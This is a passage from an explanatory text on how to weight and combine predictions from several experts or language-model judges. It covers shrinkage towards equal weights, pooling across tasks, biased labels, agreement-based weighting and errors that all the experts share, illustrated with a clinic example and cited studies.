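The clinic does not have to choose between fitted weights and equal ones. It can use a blend, with a share k of the fitted weights and 1 − k of the equal weights. Write c for the cost of estimation, s × d/T. If the fitted weights are right on average, the blend's expected squared error exceeds that of the best weights by

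(1 − k)² × g + k² × c

This is smallest when k = g/(g + c). With four experts and 100 decisions, g is 0.005 and c is 0.010, so the best k is one third. The blend's excess error is then 0.0033, compared with 0.005 for equal weights and 0.010 for fitted weights. Fitted weights alone would need another 100 decisions to match equal weights. In practice, the clinic does not know g and has to choose k by testing values on held-out cases, which loses some of the blend's advantage.

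Meta-CMAB's ridge regression already shrinks the weights, but towards zero. A clinic can shrink them towards equality instead by subtracting the experts' average rating for each case from the outcome, fitting the ridge regression to the difference, and adding the average back when it makes a prediction. Equal weights then act as a Bayesian prior, so the method gives the simple average when it has no data and moves away from it only as evidence accumulates.

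Lee and Lee (2025), also titled *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, tested this approach on five monthly US economic series, including inflation and unemployment. They combined 119 simple forecasts, fitted the weights on 480 months of data, and tested them on another 120. One method started from the simple average and made up to 3,000 very small corrections, each chosen to reduce the remaining error as much as possible. The table shows the range of squared errors across the five series, relative to the simple average.

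| Method | 1 month ahead | 2 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.18 to 2.06 | 1.14 to 1.94 | 1.46 to 1.90 |
| Average plus small corrections | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.93 to 1.01 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

Ordinary regression did worse than the average every time, even with 40 years of data, because it had only about four months per coefficient. The method that started from the average beat it in 14 of 15 comparisons, by at most 7%, and eight of those gains were statistically significant at the 10% level. Some of Lee and Lee's other methods gained more on some series but did worse than the average on others.

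Equal weights are a poor starting point if most experts give inverted advice, because the clinic then needs extra data to move away from those weights. Forbidding negative weights, another common safeguard, has a similar problem because it prevents the clinic from reversing inverted advice. However, Wang and colleagues cite studies from 1992 in which regression with this restriction was at least as accurate as the simple average and better than other regression methods.

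A clinic can also reduce the number of weights by grouping similar experts. If nine language models fall into three groups whose members make similar mistakes, the clinic can average each group and fit three weights instead of nine. At a gain of 0.005, this lowers the break-even point from 450 decisions to 150, though the clinic can no longer favour the best model within a group.

### Pooling data from many tasks

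A decision-maker with few outcomes for one task may have many from related tasks. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, used this idea in the M4 competition, in which entrants forecast 100,000 data series. FFORMA works in two stages:

1. It calculates 42 features of each training series, such as the strength of its trend, and trains a model to choose weights for nine forecasting methods from these features. The model learns which weights would have produced the smallest errors across all the training series.
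2. For a new series, it calculates the same features, looks up the weights that the model recommends, and combines the nine forecasts.

A single series might have too few observations to estimate nine weights, but thousands of series together can show which methods work best for which kinds of data. FFORMA came second in the competition, and all of the top three entries learned from many series. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (Ankile and Krange, 2022) later did significantly better than FFORMA on the same data, using automatically generated features and a more varied set of forecasting methods.

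Simple combinations still did well in M4. An equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple methods came sixth overall for single-number forecasts. FFORMA also produces a weighted average, so its success supports weights that vary with the case but provides little evidence about negative weights or interactions.

Pooling works only if the experts make similar mistakes across tasks. For example, offsets from unrelated questions made Zerhoudi's survey predictions worse. Pooling is easier with language models than with people, because a developer can have the same models answer thousands of questions with known answers before using them on a new task. The participants in the headline study rated only 48 headlines each.

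## What happens when the feedback is biased or missing

So far, the clinic's records have been short but correct. In practice, some recorded outcomes are wrong, and for many questions nobody knows the right answer. A learned function reproduces any systematic error in its *labels*, the recorded outcomes or scores it learns from. Without labels, training it requires an assumption in their place.

### How a function learns the bias of its labels

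Suppose a nurse scores each patient's recovery from 0 to 1, and scores everyone 0.10 too high. The four doctors predict recovery without bias. Their simple average doesn't use the nurse's scores, so it remains unbiased. A regression with an intercept, fitted to the nurse's scores, adds 0.10 to every prediction because the scores are 0.10 higher on average than the doctors' predictions.

The clinic may never notice, because it would normally test the regression on more of the nurse's scores.

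Biased labels can still be worth using. The regression replaces any constant bias the doctors have with the bias of the labels, so it beats the average if the labels are less biased than the doctors.

| Doctors' bias | Labels' bias | Bias of the simple average | Bias of the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
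| −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 |

In the third row, the nurse and the doctors share the same bias, so the regression finds nothing to correct.

Like the doctors' own offsets, a shift in the labels can change the clinic's choice only if it differs between treatments. If the nurse overrates only surgery, a separate intercept for surgery would introduce the error it is meant to correct.

An average avoids the nurse's bias only if its weights are fixed in advance, since learning them from the nurse's scores would give more weight to a doctor who rates everything 0.10 too high. The resulting error is limited, though, because a weighted average can never exceed the highest rating.

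Random mistakes in the labels are less serious because their effect disappears with enough patients. They increase the noise variance s in the estimation error, s × d/T, so if the variance doubles, the clinic needs twice as many patients for the same accuracy.

### A test with ten language-model judges

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) tested learned functions with both faulty labels and faulty experts. The experts were ten language-model judges, each scoring answers from 0 to 4 on one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. The functions had to predict a rater's overall score for each answer, from 0 to 10.

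The raters were simulated too. A large language model played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The researchers used 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and AI-written answers, and took each answer's label from one randomly chosen character. They fitted the rules on 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest.

The measure was R-squared, the share of the variation in the raters' scores that a rule explains. It is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for a rule that always predicts the average score.

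| Rule | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.578 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Linear baselines | 0.544 |
| Mean of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Best single judge | 0.353 |

The additive model passes each judge's score through its own smooth curve and adds the results. The neural network can also learn interactions between judges, but it scored only 0.003 higher, a difference too small to interpret with 400 test answers. The additive model worked better with simpler, smoother curves, so straight lines might have done nearly as well.

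The linear baselines take the mean of the judges' scores, or the best single judge's score, and fit a slope and an intercept to put it on the raters' scale, without fitting a separate weight for each judge. If 0.544 is the result for the rescaled mean, rescaling alone accounts for 0.046 of the network's 0.080 lead over the unscaled mean. The remaining 0.034 could come from unequal weights, nonlinear functions of the scores, or both. The appendix describes only the network and the additive model, so the study does not show how much either gains over a fitted weighted average.

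The size of the network's lead over the mean also depends on the set-up. Faustino, one of the researchers, describes an earlier version with 10,000 answers and eight characters. The network's R-squared was almost the same, at 0.57, but the mean's was only 0.24.

The judges' scores could not predict some of the variation in the labels, because the characters had different tastes. When Sprejer and colleagues used the average score of all 14 characters as the label, R-squared rose to 0.695 for the additive model and 0.690 for the network. With labels from a single character, R-squared ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student.

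One language model plays all the characters, so averaging them cannot remove a bias of that model. The judges are also language models and may share the bias, so a rule could score well by reproducing it. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and recommend checking the results against human ratings.

The harmlessness judge had little influence in the additive model, whereas the simple mean gives it a tenth of the weight. One possible reason is that the simulated raters penalized harm less than real users would, in which case the rule has learned that bias. Another is that few of the answers were harmful.

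### What corrupted labels did

Sprejer and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the raters in the training data with faulty versions. Some added random noise of up to 3 points in either direction. Others consistently scored up to 2 points too high or too low, or compressed their scores into the range from 2 to 8.

Random noise did little harm, and R-squared stayed above 0.50 with 30% of the raters corrupted. Systematic shifts and compressed scales did more harm, reducing R-squared to below 0.40 with 50% of the raters corrupted. At that point the simple mean would have been the better rule, because it uses no labels and its R-squared would have stayed at 0.498.

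However, R-squared can make a harmless change of scale look like a disaster. If a rule's predictions are unbiased and then all rise by b points, R-squared falls by

b² / variance of the raters' scores

The figures for Faustino's version imply a variance of about 7.1. At that variance, training on labels that are all 2 points too high would reduce the network's R-squared from 0.578 to about 0.01. The network would still rank every answer in the same order, so the bias would not affect which of two answers it rated higher.

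If half the labels were 2 points too high, the predictions would rise by 1 point and R-squared would fall to about 0.44. This change in the overall level of the predictions could therefore explain much of the harm from systematic shifts.

It explains less of the harm from compressed scales. If half the labels are compressed, the predictions move a fifth of the way towards 5. That should reduce R-squared by only about 0.02 to 0.05 if the average score is between 5 and 7. The actual drop was much larger, so something else must have contributed. A measure of how well the rules ranked the answers would help settle this, but the study does not include one.

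### What distorted judges did

In a second test, Sprejer and colleagues kept the labels sound but biased the judges, making them too harsh, too generous or too reluctant to give extreme scores, or shifting all their scores up or down. Each judge still ranked the answers in the same order. The mean's R-squared fell by up to 40%, while the learned rules stayed fairly stable, with the additive model the most stable.

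Much of the mean's loss may again come from the scale of its scores. A 40% fall would take its R-squared from 0.498 to about 0.30. With a variance of 7.1, a constant shift of 1.2 points on the ten-point scale could cause that drop without changing the order of any two answers. Linear regression also held up in this test, which suggests that much of the correction came from a slope and an intercept.

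What the result means depends on whether the researchers refitted the rules after distorting the judges' scores. They don't state this explicitly, but they attribute the rules' stability to corrections learned for each judge during training. This implies refitting, since a rule trained on the original scores could not have learned to correct the new distortions.

Suppose every judge becomes 0.4 points more generous after a rule has been fitted. A linear rule carries that change into its prediction, scaled by its weights, much as the mean does. Refitting the rule with accurate labels would remove the shift by adjusting the intercept. The test is therefore good evidence that learned rules can correct distortions present in their training data, but not that they can handle judges who change later. Faustino notes that any change to the set of judges requires retraining.

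### Estimating reliability from agreement

When there are no labels, experts' agreement with each other can take the place of their record against the truth. Suppose several doctors answer yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. If two of them are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

If three doctors are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, the first and second will agree on 66% of cases, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%. The left side of the formula is then 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the two values that involve the first doctor and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2p₁ − 1. So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and the clinic can work out that the first doctor is right 90% of the time without knowing any of the correct answers.

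But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Three doctors who are right only 10%, 30% and 40% of the time would agree just as often. The clinic has to assume that most of its doctors are better than chance, which excludes the inverted panels that Meta-CMAB handled well in simulations.

The independence assumption matters just as much. Suppose the second and third doctors trained together, are each right 60% of the time, and agree on 90% of cases. The first doctor is still right 90% of the time and agrees with each of them on 58% of cases. The same calculation would put the first doctor's accuracy at 59% and the others' at 95%, so the clinic would give the most weight to the two less accurate doctors, who usually make the same mistakes.

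Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, use agreement to weight language models. Their Optimal Weight rule gives a model that is right with probability x on questions with K options a weight of

ln((K − 1) × x / (1 − x))

With two options, the rule weights each model by the log-odds of its accuracy. Ai and colleagues estimate the accuracies without labels, for example by finding the values that best reproduce how often the models agree. Their main results assume that the models' errors are independent and that no model is worse than chance.

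A second rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, also uses agreement but does not estimate accuracy. With two options, it is equivalent to weighting each model's vote by its average agreement rate with the others. On a panel of four models that agree with each other at least half the time, three votes together always outweigh the fourth, so the rule can only break ties and never overturns a three-to-one majority.

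The table shows results for four models, including GPT-4o. The UltraFeedback task is to predict which of two answers is labelled as preferred in the data set, MMLU tests general knowledge, and the ARMMAN task is to predict which women will drop out of a maternal health programme.

| Task | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
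| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over a majority vote are small but consistent, and they persisted when Ai and colleagues used eight models, some from the same family. Shared errors remained a problem. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer, the majority was right 17.2% of the time and Optimal Weight 24.8%. Low accuracy was inevitable on these questions because they were selected for the models' failures.

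### Weighting judges who use different scales

Ratings are harder to combine without labels than votes, because one judge's 4 may mean the same as another's 3. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses a model from educational testing to estimate the quality of each item and the reliability of each judge together. The probability that a judge gives an item of quality θ a rating of k or higher is

σ(αθ − βₖ)

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The number α measures how strongly the judge's ratings depend on quality, and the thresholds βₖ describe how the judge uses the scale. A generous judge has low thresholds. AGORA alternates between estimating the items' quality and updating the judges' parameters. A judge's influence grows with α², so one who rates at random has almost none.

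Ahn tested AGORA on 100 random panels of five language models and measured rank correlation with human ratings. AGORA raised the correlation from the simple average's 0.543 to 0.568 on news summaries, from 0.703 to 0.729 on dialogue, and from 0.434 to 0.439 on translations. It also beat the average with only 50 items. The gain was larger when the models differed more in reliability.

AGORA assumes that the judges' ratings are independent given an answer's true quality, and that every judge tends to rate better answers higher. It can correct for one judge's generosity by comparing that judge with the others, but not for generosity that all the judges share. The model fixes the average quality at zero, so it cannot distinguish a generous panel from a good set of answers. Ahn acknowledges that the method inherits any bias common to all the judges.

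### Asking what other people will answer

Instead of collecting labels, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it. Their "surprisingly popular" method chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large city in the state. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most others to say yes. The share of "yes" votes is therefore lower than the average prediction, so the method correctly chooses "no".

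Prelec and colleagues use this example to prove that votes and confidence are not always enough. They compare it with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which the majority answers correctly. The table shows a simplified model of both questions, in which everyone reasons perfectly from what they know.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
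| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence are the same for both questions, so any rule that uses only these must give both the same answer and get one wrong. A rule that also uses the predictions can tell the questions apart.

In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It was most useful when people shared a strong bias. For example, the average art professional had only a 30% chance of recognising that a work worth $100,000 was worth more than $30,000, and the majority was right about such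 works only 10% of the time. The method needed only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, to classify a work as expensive.

The method's guarantee assumes a very large group whose members have independent evidence and know how the vote would split if each answer were true. It also requires that some members know what the others don't. If the available evidence misleads everyone, the method will give the wrong answer.

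Ai and colleagues adapted the method to language models and found that it did worse than a majority vote. They suggest that models have less of the systematic bias that the method corrects. Another possible reason is that they calculated the models' predictions from how often their answers coincided across many questions, instead of asking the models directly. Predictions calculated this way cannot show that a model knows a particular question is misleading. With two options, their version gives more weight to models that disagree with the others more often, so the least reliable models tend to get the most weight. Inverse Surprising Popularity instead gives more weight to models that agree with the others more often.

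The table summarises what these methods rely on in place of labels.

| Method | Information used | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Weight, with estimated accuracies | Agreement between models | Independent errors; no model worse than chance |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | Agreement between models | Independent errors; no model worse than chance |
| AGORA | Ratings | Independent ratings for a given quality; every judge tends to rate better items higher |
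| Surprisingly popular | Votes and predictions of others' votes | Some people have the missing knowledge; people know how the vote would split under each answer |

### When biases cancel

A plain average can remove bias without labels or estimated weights if the experts are biased in opposite directions. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) measured whether four language-model judges favoured long answers. The correlation between score and answer length was −0.177 for one judge and +0.234 for another. For the average of all four judges' scores, it was +0.010, which was not significantly different from zero.

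This result depended on the choice of judges. The stronger models penalised length and the small ones rewarded it, so a panel of only small models might have kept the bias. The clinic also needs labels, or at least a suspicion about a specific feature such as length, to know which bias to look for.

Apartsin and Aperstein also weighted judges by their agreement with the panel. When they added three useless judges to the original four, the average's correlation with the correct scores fell from 0.238 to 0.126, but agreement weighting kept it at 0.228. The method also worked with six judges who scored at random, because their scores did not agree with each other. But when the panel had four good judges and five who shared the same systematic error, the method gave those five all the weight and inverted the ranking.

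They recommend choosing judges from different developers to prevent such coalitions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* offers some support for this, since it found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found little difference among leading models. On a test of choosing the better answer, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 for pairs from different developers and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

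Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel's errors more independent, raising the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just three leading models.

### Errors that everyone shares

In the test of 15 models on Colombian law, the majority vote missed 43 questions that at least one model answered correctly. The majority got 257 of the 305 multiple-choice questions right, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 276 right. On 300 questions, at least one model was right.

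Closing the first gap, of 19 questions, requires knowing which model is best. A learned rule could identify that model from labelled questions and give it most of the weight. A rule based on agreement might also close some of the gap, since the four strongest models tended to give the same answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that no rule without labels can recover the models' collective knowledge, but the only such rule it tested was a majority vote.

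Getting from 276 to 300 is much harder, because the clinic would have to know which model to trust on each question. Luck could also account for much of the 300. If 15 people guessed independently among the four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

On each of 27 questions, at most three of the 15 models were right. Some of these questions depended on a document the models did not have or a court ruling too recent for them to know. In others, the right answer was "none of the above" or "both", which the models tended to avoid. One question had an error in an answer option, so even expert-checked labels can contain mistakes.

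Consensus between models can still be useful. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a consensus of several models was the best way to choose among 12 candidate answers without an answer key. On one of seven benchmarks, it was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for choosing the answer that the original model gave most often. But errors shared by the models limited its accuracy.

No analysis of the ratings alone can reveal an error that every expert makes. For example, the doctors at two clinics might all rate a treatment at 0.50 for every patient. The doctors in the first clinic are accurate, but in the second the true chance is 0.30, so their ratings are 0.20 too high. Because the ratings are the same in both clinics, so is every average, agreement rate and weight estimated from them. Subtracting 0.20 would correct the ratings in the second clinic but make them wrong in the first.

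The same argument applies to errors that affect only some patients. If all the doctors misread the same symptoms in the same way, their ratings are the same as they would be if that reading were correct.

### Using a small trusted sample

A clinic can detect a shared error only with information from outside the panel, but it may not need much. If the doctors' average is too high by a constant amount, about 100 reliable outcomes are enough to estimate that amount to within 0.10 with 95% confidence, even at the maximum noise variance of 0.25.

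The clinic can use the same patients to check whether its ordinary records are biased. Suppose it telephones 100 patients chosen at random and finds that its records wrongly list ten of them as recovered. The records then overstate the recovery rate by about 0.10, give or take 0.06. The clinic can subtract 0.10 from the predictions of a function fitted to its full records. If the records overstate recovery more for one treatment than another, it needs a separate sample for each.

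Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small trusted sample to choose between voting methods. They trained a rule to make this choice from 100 labelled examples, and when they applied it to eight data sets on factual accuracy, it chose a plain majority vote every time.
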